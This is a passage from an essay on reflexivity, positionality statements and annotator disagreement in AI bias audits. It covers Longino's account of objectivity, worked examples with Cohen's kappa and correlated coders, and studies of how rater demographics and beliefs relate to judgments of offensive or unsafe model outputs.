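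Positionality statements used to be even rarer in software engineering. In *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024) searched 131 papers on diversity in the field, published up to May 2020, and did not find the word "positionality" or "reflexivity" in any of them. One paper had a section headed "Position Statement", and a closer reading found related remarks in four others. One of the four addressed the worry that its researchers had misread survey responses by noting that the team consisted of two women and two men. This would be reassuring only if the women and men had read the responses separately and compared results. Another reported that its researchers had kept interviews with Black women whose experiences differed from the researchers' own, a decision readers can judge.

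De Sousa and colleagues also wrote to 285 authors of the 131 papers, and 21 replied. They say that anonymous review and researchers' image of their field as objective hinder wider use. Because only 7% replied, the survey probably overrepresents people already interested in the subject.

### Objections and replies

Savolainen and colleagues (2023), in *Positionality and Its Problems*, argue that scholars should avoid positionality statements. They think nobody can write a credible one, because whatever limits an author's view of the subject also limits her view of herself. The feminist geographer Gillian Rose similarly argued in 1997 that researchers who try to make their position fully transparent assume they can see themselves and the power relations around them completely. In her view, this assumption repeats the god trick Haraway had criticised.

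This is a good argument against promising a complete account, but a partial one can still be useful. The auditor can notice that she left out a phrase, and restore it, without fully understanding herself. Soedirgo and Glas agree that self-reflection has limits, so they involve other people. Soedirgo had thought about her religion and ethnicity but not her age until a research assistant pointed out that interviewees probably saw her as young and naive.

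Savolainen and colleagues also consider the statements unnecessary because, in their view, science reduces bias through collective scrutiny and not through the biographies of individual scholars. This is a strong objection to a list of identities but a much weaker one to a decision log, which gives other researchers far more to scrutinise. *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, a reply on the British higher-education site Wonkhe, argues that good statements put claims to knowledge in context and do not disclose personal details for their own sake. The two sides may not be far apart on this point, since Savolainen and colleagues insist on transparent methods and Savolainen grants in UnHerd that scholars should be sensitive to the biases in their own biographies.

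They disagree more clearly about whether journals should ask for personal information. Savolainen and colleagues believe that such requests undermine the norms that keep research impartial, an objection in the spirit of Merton's universalism. In UnHerd, Savolainen cites a paediatrics journal that listed the lack of a reflexivity statement among its reasons for rejecting a study. FAccT avoids this problem by making statements optional and keeping identifying ones out of review, though readers still learn who the authors are after publication. The dispute continues in psychology, where *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026) criticises the assumptions behind such statements.

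Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality Statements as a Function of Coloniality*, object for very different reasons. They reject the usual defence of neutral science and support reflexivity that changes what researchers do. But they think a public confession of privilege can strengthen the hierarchy it describes. They argue that when a white scholar declares her privilege, she draws attention back to herself, relieves her guilt and gains a reputation for honesty. She also reminds colleagues of colour, especially women of colour, of her higher standing.

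Gani and Khan base this on theory and on the experiences of academics of colour, including a mostly female audience at a 2019 conference who recognised the description. This evidence cannot show how often confessions have these effects, but it identifies a possible harm that counting statements would not reveal. The first statement about the sari audit is open to their criticism because the author gets credit for candour by acknowledging that her background "has shaped this research", without having to change anything.

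Disclosure can also be harder for some authors than for others. Glessmer, in *Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements*, summarises a 2022 article by Massoud about burdens that fall mostly on minority researchers. Writing a statement may bring back memories of assault or injustice, and readers may care more about the author's identity than her theory. *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research* adds that people with hidden identities have further difficulty deciding how much to reveal. For example, an auditor from a caste that others treat as inferior might have to choose between exposing herself to prejudice and appearing to have nothing to declare. Singh and colleagues conclude that authors should decide for themselves what to include and that nobody should treat a statement as a mark of rigour. A decision log is less intrusive because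 an auditor can record a choice and its correction while saying very little about herself.

The sociologist Michael Lynch argued in 2000 that reflexivity is not a special virtue. He pointed out that people rely on some form of it whenever they give an account of anything, so it cannot make one group of scholars more critical or truthful than the rest. Lynch thought a particular piece of reflection matters only if it turns up something interesting. Soedirgo's second look at her interviews meets that standard, since it changed her explanation of the conflict.

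### Effects on findings and on readers

None of these studies shows that reflexivity makes findings more accurate. Soedirgo and Glas describe their own projects, Cambo and Gergle offer a demonstration, and Arzberger and colleagues had no comparison group. Schroeder and colleagues call for tests of which measures encourage reflexivity. Even if some measures worked, researchers would still need to find out whether more reflexive auditors make fewer mistakes. They could give several teams the same captions, ask a random half of the teams to keep decision logs, and have outsiders check the reports for errors without knowing which teams kept logs.

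In 2021, the psychologists Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer published two experiments on how laypeople respond to "me-search", research on a subject that concerns the researcher personally. Participants read about researchers who studied LGBTQ issues or veganism, some of whom had a personal connection to the topic. Participants who viewed the topic favourably trusted researchers with such a connection more, and those who viewed it unfavourably trusted them less. If readers of audits react in the same way, an auditor who mentions that she married in a sari will make her count of 46 more convincing to people who sympathise with her subject and less convincing to those who don't, although the captions are the same.

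## The view that objectivity comes from criticism among differently placed people

A decision log can contain only the choices its author noticed making. An auditor who has always heard "costume" used for fancy dress may not realise that her reading of the captions depends on this, so she will not write it down. The philosopher Helen Longino thinks that other people are needed to find such assumptions. On her view, an auditor can have biases as long as people who do not share them can challenge her and she has to answer them.

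### Background assumptions

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. For example, a correlation between a hormone and a behaviour is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not merely by-products of them. With a different assumption, the same data would support a different hypothesis.

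The count of 46 captions has the same gap. It is evidence that the model demeans brides only if one assumes that "costume" suggests fancy dress rather than national dress. Two auditors could accept every number and still disagree because each takes a different meaning for granted.

Longino calls these links background assumptions. Researchers seldom state them, and social values can enter science through them. Since no procedure removes them automatically, she argues that testing a claim against data is not enough to justify it. The data, the reasoning and the assumptions must also survive criticism from people with different perspectives.

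Colleagues can easily catch an assumption that only one researcher makes. Like Harding, Longino expects them to miss one they all share, and she adds that they may become more confident in it because it has survived so much discussion. She therefore wants communities to be open to outside criticism as well. But she does not require them to drop an assumption whenever a critic shows that it lacks firm support. They may keep it if it fits their values, aims and accepted data, as long as they stop treating it as certain. The auditor could keep her reading of "costume" and state that it depends on a contestable view of the word's meaning.

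The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology* describes what the philosopher Louise Antony called the "bias paradox", which is that feminist philosophers who say nobody is impartial also criticise male scientists for being partial. Antony's answer is that some biases lead towards the truth and others away from it, and that evidence can show which do. Longino's account suggests another answer, that the trouble with male bias in an all-male field would be that nobody there was likely to question it.

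### Four conditions for a coding team

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), Longino sets four conditions for a community's criticism to be effective. Suppose a professor and a research assistant who was married in a sari are coding the sari captions as demeaning or harmless.

The community needs venues for criticism. The team could hold a weekly meeting at which either coder may reopen a decision, and keep a public file of captions and codes so that people outside the team can criticize them. The assistant has no such venue if she only emails a spreadsheet to the professor.

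There must also be uptake, meaning that people respond to criticism and their beliefs change over time to reflect it. If the assistant objects to "ethnic outfit" at four meetings and nobody answers her, the team fails this condition. The professor could meet it by giving a good reason for rejecting the objection, though rejecting every objection would be hard to defend.

The third condition is that people share public standards for judging criticism. A codebook that defines "demeaning" lets the assistant argue that a code breaks the team's own rule. She must also be able to criticise the definition, for example because it covers insults but not condescension. A team could misuse this condition by using its definition to dismiss every objection to that definition as irrelevant. Longino tries to prevent this by arguing that standards deserve their authority only while they serve the community's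 aims.

The last and most controversial condition is "tempered equality" of intellectual authority. Everyone is initially presumed able to contribute, whatever their rank, but people can lose equal standing if they do not engage with criticism. The professor may not discount the assistant's reading because the assistant has no doctorate. The team may eventually stop answering a company spokesman who keeps repeating an objection that it has refuted. Having married in a sari does not give the assistant the last word either. Here Longino differs from philosophers who think that some social positions let people see more.

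### What papers call validation

Researchers who write that they validated their codes may mean that they calculated an agreement score, discussed the codes until they agreed, checked their readings with the people concerned, or invited criticism from outside the team, and these procedures support different claims.

The usual agreement score for two coders is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

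κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at their own rate. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose the professor flags all 46 captions that contain "costume", while the assistant flags 36 of those and 14 others, such as "a woman in an ethnic outfit". They agree on these 36 captions and on the 140 that neither flags, so pₒ is 176/200, or 0.88. The professor flags 23% of captions and the assistant 25%, so pₑ is 0.23 × 0.25 + 0.77 × 0.75 = 0.635. Kappa is therefore 0.245/0.365, or about 0.67.

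The correction for chance agreement matters most when coders flag very few captions. If two coders each flag two of the 200 captions for white gowns as demeaning and have none in common, they agree on 98% of the captions, but the lack of overlap puts kappa slightly below zero.

A high kappa shows that two coders apply a rule in the same way, but not that the rule is good. Coders who flagged every caption containing the word "red" would score 1. A low kappa may mean that the coders were careless, that the rule is vague, or that the coders really read the captions differently. To find out which, someone has to look at the 24 captions on which they disagreed.

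Some researchers prefer to resolve differences in interpretation through discussion. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, questioned 25 professionals at a software company based in Brazil about warning signs of bias in AI projects and identified six, including unbalanced datasets and homogeneous teams. One researcher led the coding of the answers, the other two helped to check and refine it, and they settled all disagreements in meetings. They chose this method over kappa, a statistical measure of agreement between coders, because their analysis was interpretive.

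A good argument for discussion is that it brings out people's reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, point out that when people disagree, they expect each other to justify their views, which gives the group more evidence. A majority vote can lose that evidence. In one example, an evaluator sees a privacy risk in an AI system's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Her colleagues don't know about those datasets, so they outvote her and treat her answer as noise.

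Fazelpour and Fleisher also argue that agreement carries more weight when people reach it in different ways. The assistant may object to "costume" because strangers have used the word to mock her, while the professor may object because of how newspapers have used it about foreigners. Their agreement is then stronger evidence than if both had taken the objection from the same article.

Discussion within a team cannot show whether other people would have reached the same conclusion. Two of the three researchers in the Brazilian study had introduced the concept it was built on, "fairness debt", which means the long-term harm that can build up from development decisions that neglect fairness. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation, and say that they kept notes on their decisions and challenged one another's findings, but these challenges came from within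 the team. They had tested their interview questions on two fairness researchers outside the team, who may have shared some of their assumptions.

Researchers can also look outside the team and ask the people concerned whether an interpretation is right. De Souza Santos and colleagues do not mention doing this when describing their method, although their interviewees could have said whether the six warning signs matched what they meant. Asking can reveal that a researcher has misunderstood someone, as Harris would have misunderstood the Brazilian children had he not asked about their shoes. It does not show how common an output is or why a model produces it. People may also agree with a researcher out of politeness. When a finding criticises the people concerned, their denial is weak evidence against it. Google's designers, for instance, would have had a motive to reject what the image-search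 audit implied about their attitudes.

Critics from outside the team can find assumptions that all its members share. A linguist might point out that both coders judged "costume" by British usage, although the model learned from captions written in many countries. But a critic from the same research field may share the team's blind spots. Longino distinguishes a narrow sense of justification, in which a claim survives criticism from every perspective within a community, from a broad sense, in which it also survives criticism from every perspective outside it. She notes that some useful critics may be too distant in space or time to consult. An auditor can therefore say who has criticised her reading, but not that it would survive every criticism.

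### Two coders with the same blind spot

Agreement between two coders is stronger evidence when they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose every output is either stereotyping or harmless, and each coder flags 80% of the stereotyping outputs and 20% of the harmless ones. A flag from one coder then multiplies the odds that an output is stereotyping by 4, because coders are four times as likely to flag a stereotyping output as a harmless one.

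If the coders judge independently, both flag 64% of the stereotyping outputs (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the harmless ones (0.2 × 0.2). Two flags therefore multiply the odds by 16. Now suppose that the second coder copies the first in a share c of cases and judges independently in the rest. Once the first has flagged a stereotyping output, the second flags it too with probability c + (1 − c) × 0.8. For a harmless output, the probability is c + (1 − c) × 0.2. If s is the share of stereotyping outputs that each coder flags and f the share of harmless ones, two flags multiply the odds by

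(s / f) × [c + (1 − c)s] / [c + (1 − c)f]

If the second coder copies half the time, this is 4 × 0.9/0.6 = 6. If she always copies, it is 4, the same as for one coder alone. The table also shows the share of stereotyping outputs that both coders miss, and the kappa they would get if half of all outputs were stereotyping.

| Second coder copies the first | Two flags multiply the odds by | Stereotyping outputs that both miss | Kappa |
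|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 | 4% | 0.36 |
| Half the time | 6 | 12% | 0.68 |
| Always | 4 | 20% | 1.00 |

In this example, kappa rises as the evidence gets weaker. A reviewer who looked only at kappa would prefer the coder who copies and might reject the independent pair as unreliable.

This can happen without deliberate copying. The same formula applies if both coders follow a shared rule in a share c of cases, and that rule is right as often as each coder working alone. They might have learned the rule in the same seminar on stereotypes, and would then flag the same harmless captions and miss the same harmful ones.

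A difference in identity therefore makes agreement more informative only if it lowers c. An Indian woman and a British man who both rely on that seminar might have a c of 0.5, so that two flags multiply the odds by 6. Two British women, one a linguist and the other a theatre designer, might have a c of 0.1, so that two flags multiply the odds by nearly 12. These values are invented, and in real teams people with different backgrounds may well make different mistakes. But an auditor cannot tell from a list of two coders' identities how independent they are.

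She could estimate c by mixing in captions that everyone accepts as harmless. At the error rates above, two coders would both flag about 4% of these if they judged independently, and about 12% if c were 0.5. But this works only for captions whose status nobody disputes, and coders may rely most on a shared theory when a caption is hard to judge.

### Diversity and advantage

Jeong's distinction between epistemic advantage and the benefits of diversity also fits the formula. If the advantage thesis is right, marginalised coders can have a higher s or a lower f. If the diversity thesis is right, a mixed group can have a lower c, because its members make different mistakes.

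Coders' independence can matter as much as their experience. If two women's experience lets them each flag 90% of stereotyping outputs and only 10% of harmless ones, but they apply a shared rule in half of all cases, a flag from both multiplies the odds that an output is stereotyping by about 15.5. Two ordinary coders who judge independently do slightly better, at 16.

Jeong describes two ways diversity can help. People with different biases are less likely to agree on a false conclusion, and they bring different evidence and notice different assumptions. One of Jeong's examples is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who could collect data on Argentina and wanted to, and so explained things that mainstream European and American economics had not.

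The two theses can lead to different hiring decisions. If four of a team's five coders married in saris and the fifth leaves, the diversity thesis would favour replacing her with someone whose experience the team lacks. The advantage thesis would favour another woman who had married in a sari and thought critically about it. Jeong also notes that the advantage thesis is an argument about ability, so an opponent can reply that the team should test all the applicants and hire the best. That reply does not defeat the diversity thesis, because an applicant with a lower score may still catch what the others miss. But the diversity thesis gives the team no reason to trust her over the others when they disagree.

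In *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021) draw on psychology and organisational research to explain how diversity might help teams that build machine learning systems. One route, which they call cognitive, is that people with different backgrounds may have different knowledge and skills. In Spanish, for example, the words used in hate speech vary from country to country, so a team labelling Spanish posts may need people who know each local dialect. This route matters most for complex tasks and very little for routine ones, so a varied background may help a team decide what to count besides the word "costume" but will not help with the counting itself.

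The other route, information elaboration, is how people share and examine what they know. Members of a homogeneous group tend to assume the others already know what they know, so they leave things out. They also feel pressure to agree and are too quick to trust people like themselves. In a visibly mixed group, people expect differences and are more likely to explain themselves, even if their views turn out similar. The professor might explain why she finds "ethnic outfit" harmless to an assistant from another background, but not to a colleague she has known for years.

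These benefits are not guaranteed. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that reviews combining many studies found effects ranging from positive to slightly negative. In some experiments, mixed groups gave more correct answers but felt less comfortable and less certain, so a team that judged its meetings by how pleasant they were might misjudge how well it had worked. An experiment on programmers found no effect of identity, but it is weak evidence about either route because each programmer worked alone on a task that the researchers had largely fixed in advance.

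Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish three meanings of "diverse". A diverse group can have equal numbers from each category, match a wider population, or differ from whoever usually dominates. A team of four coders that matched the British population would probably include nobody who had married in a sari. The third meaning fits best if the aim is to find assumptions that most auditors share.

### When discussion ends in deference

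Discussion may produce agreement only because everyone gives way to the most senior person. The research assistant depends on the professor for her next contract, and may decide that "ethnic outfit" is not worth an argument. In the formula, c would then approach 1, and her agreement would add almost nothing. Longino could rightly reply that such a team breaks the condition of tempered equality, so its consensus does not count as objective, but a reader who sees only the final codes cannot tell whether anyone gave way. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga add that diversity is more likely to help where power is fairly equal, and that bringing in people from marginalised groups where it is not may set them up to fail.

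A record of the codes from before the discussion would help. If the professor got her way on 22 of the 24 captions on which the coders had split, chance would be an unlikely explanation, since coin flips would favor her at least 22 times only about once in 56,000 tries. She might have won because she was the better coder or because she was the boss. Both coders' written reasons would help a reader judge which, especially if the assistant had given hers first.

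More communication is not always better, even among equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mathematical model by Kevin Zollman in which researchers learn from one another's results. They are more likely to settle on a wrong theory when everyone hears from everyone than when each hears from only two neighbours, though they also settle faster. Other modellers found that this risk almost disappears in larger groups, or when one theory is clearly better. A coding team is small and its captions are hard to judge, so its members have some reason to code separately before they discuss the captions.

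The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that a community needs to agree at all. She thinks stubborn individuals can be useful because they keep considering evidence that the community would discard if it reached a consensus. Longino places more weight on discussion, but she also accepts that there may be more than one correct account of the same thing. An auditor could follow both philosophers by publishing the disagreements that remain after discussion. If the coders still disagreed about all 24 captions, she would report that both found 36 captions demeaning and at least one found 60 demeaning, and she would give the coders' reasons for each disputed caption.

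## Do raters from different groups judge the same outputs differently?

An auditor with only two coders can't tell whether they disagree because they belong to different groups or simply because they are different people. But researchers have collected judgements of the same texts and chatbot replies from hundreds or thousands of raters. They have used these to examine whether groups differ on average and whether knowing a rater's group helps predict that rater's judgement, two questions that are easy to confuse.

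Groups often differ on average, but group membership is a poor predictor of how an individual will judge a text. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which many people judged each text. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation between raters' judgments of the same text, and in two of the datasets the highest figure was below 3%. Pairs of raters agreed 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group raised that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

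### How a clear difference can predict so little

Suppose 200 women who married in saris and 200 other people rate the caption "a woman in a red costume" from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very demeaning). The women average 58 and the others 50, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2. The 8-point gap is four times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

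For two groups of equal size, the share of the total variance that membership explains is

(D/2)² / [(D/2)² + σ²]

where D is the gap between the averages and σ is the standard deviation within each group. Here that is 16/416, or 3.8%. Somebody who guesses 54 for everyone will typically be wrong by 20.4 points, and somebody who knows each person's group and guesses its average will be wrong by 20.0. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman from the first group will give a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the second only 61% of the time.

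Averages are easier to predict because individual differences cancel out. If 25 people from each group rate the caption, the first group's average will be higher 92% of the time. The gap between the groups can also change how the caption is labeled. If any score above 54 counts as "demeaning", about 58% of the first group and 42% of the second will call the caption demeaning, so a majority vote would label it demeaning in the first group but not in the second.

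Wang, Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they asked language models to predict people's judgements. Telling the models a rater's demographic profile barely helped them predict that rater's judgements (balanced accuracy rose from 0.587 to 0.589, where guessing gives 0.5). But when they averaged the predictions for everyone who had judged a text, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.132. They explain that the unpredictable part of individual judgements shrinks as 1/n when averaged over n people, which makes small group effects visible.

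That may be only part of the reason. A model given only the text may produce the same yes or no for every rater, so its average will be close to 0 or 1 even if people are evenly split. Adding different profiles would vary its answers and bring the average nearer the middle, even if those answers didn't reflect how the groups actually differ. Giving the models shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement depends on the true ones.

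### Predicting an individual rater

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) is named after the mistake of assuming that what holds for a group on average holds for each of its members. The researchers used 111,780 judgements of online comments by 5,002 Americans to train a model to predict whether each person would call a comment toxic. One version of the model had a component for each gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. In another version, the researchers kept the groups the same size but assigned people to them at random.

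The real groups gave no significant improvement. For women, the model scored 62.3 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy with the real gender groups and 62.4 with the random ones. However, every version had also learned from each person's earlier judgements, so the experiment shows only that demographics add little to those judgements, not that they carry no information.

*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with large language models. Training the models on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings, but training them on each rater's own ratings improved the predictions by a relatively large margin. This suggests that readers of an audit would learn more about how the auditor judges from a sample of her labels than from a list of her identities.

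Some studies find no difference even between group averages. Biester and colleagues (2022) compared men's and women's judgments on four language tasks and found no significant differences, according to Orlikowski and colleagues. Those tasks were general, and Orlikowski and colleagues expect group membership to matter more when the texts are about the groups being compared.

### Counting people instead of ratings

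A 2026 reanalysis casts doubt on some of the differences reported earlier between groups of raters. Pei and Jurgens, in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), recruited raters who matched the US population in sex, age and race, and found that several traits affected how offensive they found Reddit comments. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, in *Who and What?* (2026), repeated the analysis, but all the significant effects disappeared when they then allowed each rater a personal baseline to account for some people being stricter overall.

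The estimates hardly changed. Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher than the reference group on a five-point scale in the first analysis and 0.19 points higher in the second. But the standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160. The collection contains about 13,000 ratings from only 262 people, roughly 50 each. An analysis without personal baselines treats one strict rater's 50 ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence about her group. With the larger standard error, the true difference could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.5, so it remains unclear whether the groups differ, and finding out would require more raters.

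Maurer and colleagues also randomly split the 4,309 raters in another collection into two halves with similar demographics. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both. An auditor who recruits a second panel with the same mix of ages, genders and countries should therefore not expect it to reproduce every pattern in the first.

Raters' traits can explain more of the variation in ratings when considered in combination. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance, and 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3% in a separate analysis. The strongest trait predictors of high ratings were experience of online toxicity and frequent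 use of social media. Race did not enter the model as a predictor on its own. This supports asking raters about relevant experiences directly instead of using race as a proxy.

Race can also have a large effect on ratings while explaining little of their variance. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that Black raters would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of white raters, while gender and age had no significant effect. Yet differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and everything else. Multiplying the odds by 5.5 would raise the probability of a "sexist" label from 50% to 85% for a borderline tweet, but only from 0.1% to about 0.5% for one that almost everyone considers harmless. Differences between groups therefore matter most for doubtful outputs, such as "costume".

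### Beliefs and identities

People who share a race or gender can hold very different beliefs, and those beliefs may predict their judgements better than race or gender does. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts, five of them anti-Black, and then answer questions about their attitudes. The table shows how strongly raters' traits were associated with how offensive they found the five anti-Black posts. The last column is calculated from the published effect sizes. The shares overlap, so they cannot be added together.

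| Rater's trait | Effect size | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | r = −0.51 | 26% |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | r = 0.45 | 20% |
| Conservative politics | r = −0.37 | 14% |
| Being a woman rather than a man | d = 0.32 | 2.5% |
| Being Black rather than white | d = 0.30 | 1% |

Black raters gave the posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. The share for race is low partly because only 13% of the raters were Black. With equal numbers of Black and white raters, it would be about 2%, still far below the share for beliefs.

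The comparison somewhat overstates how well raters' beliefs predict their ratings. The scale for racist beliefs measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts said that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to find it offensive, so the scale and the rating partly measure the same opinion. Even so, auditors cannot get a panel with varied views by recruiting on race and gender alone.

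Sap and colleagues predicted that white raters would find posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, more offensive than Black raters would, but they found no significant difference. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and conservatives found posts in the dialect both more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Toxicity detectors can also reflect some raters' views more than others'. Sap and colleagues compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated better with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). An auditor who used such a detector to find insults might adopt its raters' views without knowing whose they were.

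### Raters who belong to the group concerned

Differences between groups of raters should be easier to find when the outputs are about the raters' own group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. The researchers had selected two-thirds of the comments because they mentioned one of the two groups.

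Most of the differences were statistically significant but small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, the control raters would call about 19.3% toxic. The control pool and the African American pool did not differ significantly on toxicity. African American raters labeled more comments as identity attacks and threats than the control pool did, but fewer as insults, so they were not consistently stricter.

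The average toxicity scores of a specialised pool and the control pool differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since two panels of five people from the same pool would also differ sometimes. Goyal and colleagues note that 71% of the disputed comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those with identical averages. But 71% is only slightly more than the two-thirds of all sampled comments that did so, so mentioning an identity was not enough to make a comment divisive.

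The recruitment process may have hidden larger differences between the pools. Candidates answered 50 screening questions, read an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and had to get at least 75% right to continue. The questions left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but candidates in every pool still learned the same general idea of toxicity from them.

Later researchers had larger panels judge each output. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection in which 104 Americans judged the safety of chatbot replies in the same 350 conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) combines these judgements with others from the United States and India, for a total of 252 raters and 1,340 conversations.

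In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when they return. Nine of 25 white raters and 16 of 23 Black raters called this unsafe. If the groups did not differ, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly 2% of the time, so about 7 of the 350 conversations might show one as unlikely. The history of lynching is a good reason to think this gap is real, but one example cannot show how common such gaps are.

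Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. South Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a reply safe, and East Asian women were less likely than white men to call one unsafe. The estimate for East Asian women comes from very few people, because only 24 raters, including men, were in the "Asian" category. *GRASP* (2023), which compares agreement within groups with agreement across them, also found systematic disagreement for some combinations of traits. Averaging over all women or all Asian raters could hide such differences.

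Profession may have made a bigger difference than any of these traits. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority verdicts differed from those of in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. In 30%, the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their stricter verdicts may reflect company policy as much as skill. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a successor to this collection that covers generated images, also found that groups differed. It records raters' reasons in their own words, much as reflexive annotating does.

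In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) asked people to provoke a chatbot into hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, then had members of that group judge the conversations. They also gave some conversations to outsiders. Group members judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases and outsiders in 41%, a statistically significant difference. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which is not a significant difference. Even for hate speech, group membership would explain less than 1% of the variance in verdicts if there were equal numbers of members and outsiders.

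The paper's text gives outsiders' rate for the two rules combined as 30%, but a table gives it as 39%. Neither can be right if each verdict counts once, because the rate was 41% for each rule separately. Only 17% of the conversations had verdicts from both insiders and outsiders. Comparing the two groups' verdicts on those conversations would show whether the gap comes from the raters or from the conversations they were given.

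The raters' explanations suggest that the two groups noticed different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user said. A difference of 9 percentage points in the totals can therefore understate how much the groups differ in which conversations they flag and why.

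Weidinger and colleagues also added a step called arbitration. Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their verdicts. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third rater read both explanations and gave a verdict with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a reader can still see the original disagreement. Arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of picking a side. Some disputes turned out to be about the instructions, such as whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype breaks the rule. An auditor can fix that by rewriting the rule, but she would miss this if she assumed that the raters disagreed because of their identities.

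### Skin tone

Raters can also affect how an audit categorizes people, and therefore its descriptive findings. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators matched people in photographs to one of ten skin tones on the Monk scale, following a ten-page protocol that required them to ignore race and lighting. Two annotators still chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, although they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. A single expert labelled all 3,564 people in the collection, which makes the labels consistent but means they all reflect that expert's habits.

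These differences are sometimes systematic. *The Gendered Impacts of Perceived Skin Tone* (2026) cites a study of US interviews from the early 1990s, in which white interviewers recorded Black respondents' skin as darker than Black interviewers did. The pattern reversed when Black interviewers assessed white respondents.

Professional training can matter too. Schumann and colleagues, in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), report that photographers tended to judge the skin visible in a picture, while some dermatologists tried to infer the colour of untanned skin under the clothes. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things. Reviewers of the paper asked what qualified the unnamed expert who had supplied its ground truth. This was Ellis Monk, who studies skin tone and created the scale. He is therefore an authority on how to apply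 it, but his expertise does not settle whether an audit should measure visible or untanned skin.

In *Skin Deep* (2023), Barrett and colleagues reviewed earlier projects and found that methods of labelling skin tone varied greatly and that researchers seldom documented them well. In their own experiments, image type and task set-up affected how much annotators agreed.

A one-step difference in how annotators rate skin tone can change an audit's result. Suppose a face classifier makes 10 errors on 40 people whom an annotator labels as darker-skinned (25%) and 3 errors on 60 whom she labels as lighter-skinned (5%). A second annotator rates 20 borderline people one step darker, which moves them into the darker group. The classifier got one of them wrong, so the error rates become 11 out of 60 (18%) and 2 out of 40 (5%), and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 13. *Gender Shades* had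 much larger gaps, so its main result is less sensitive to such shifts. An auditor with a smaller gap could recalculate it with each annotator's labels and report the range.

### An audit with two authors

The Google image-search audit had two authors, a Black woman and a white man. If they disagreed about a label, nobody could tell whether the cause was race, gender, profession, beliefs or temperament, because only one person had each combination of traits. If they agreed, that would not show that Black women and white men generally agree. In the invented example about saris, if one person were picked from each group, their ratings of the caption would be in the opposite order to the group averages 39% of the time.

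Having the same two people read more labels, even all 17,944, does not solve this, because the sample is still two people and each rater's habits affect everything she rates, as Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis showed. An auditor would need about 100 raters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap in the sari example. Most of the studies here concern insults in English, so the gap for wedding captions could be larger or smaller, and the auditor should run a small pilot before choosing a number.

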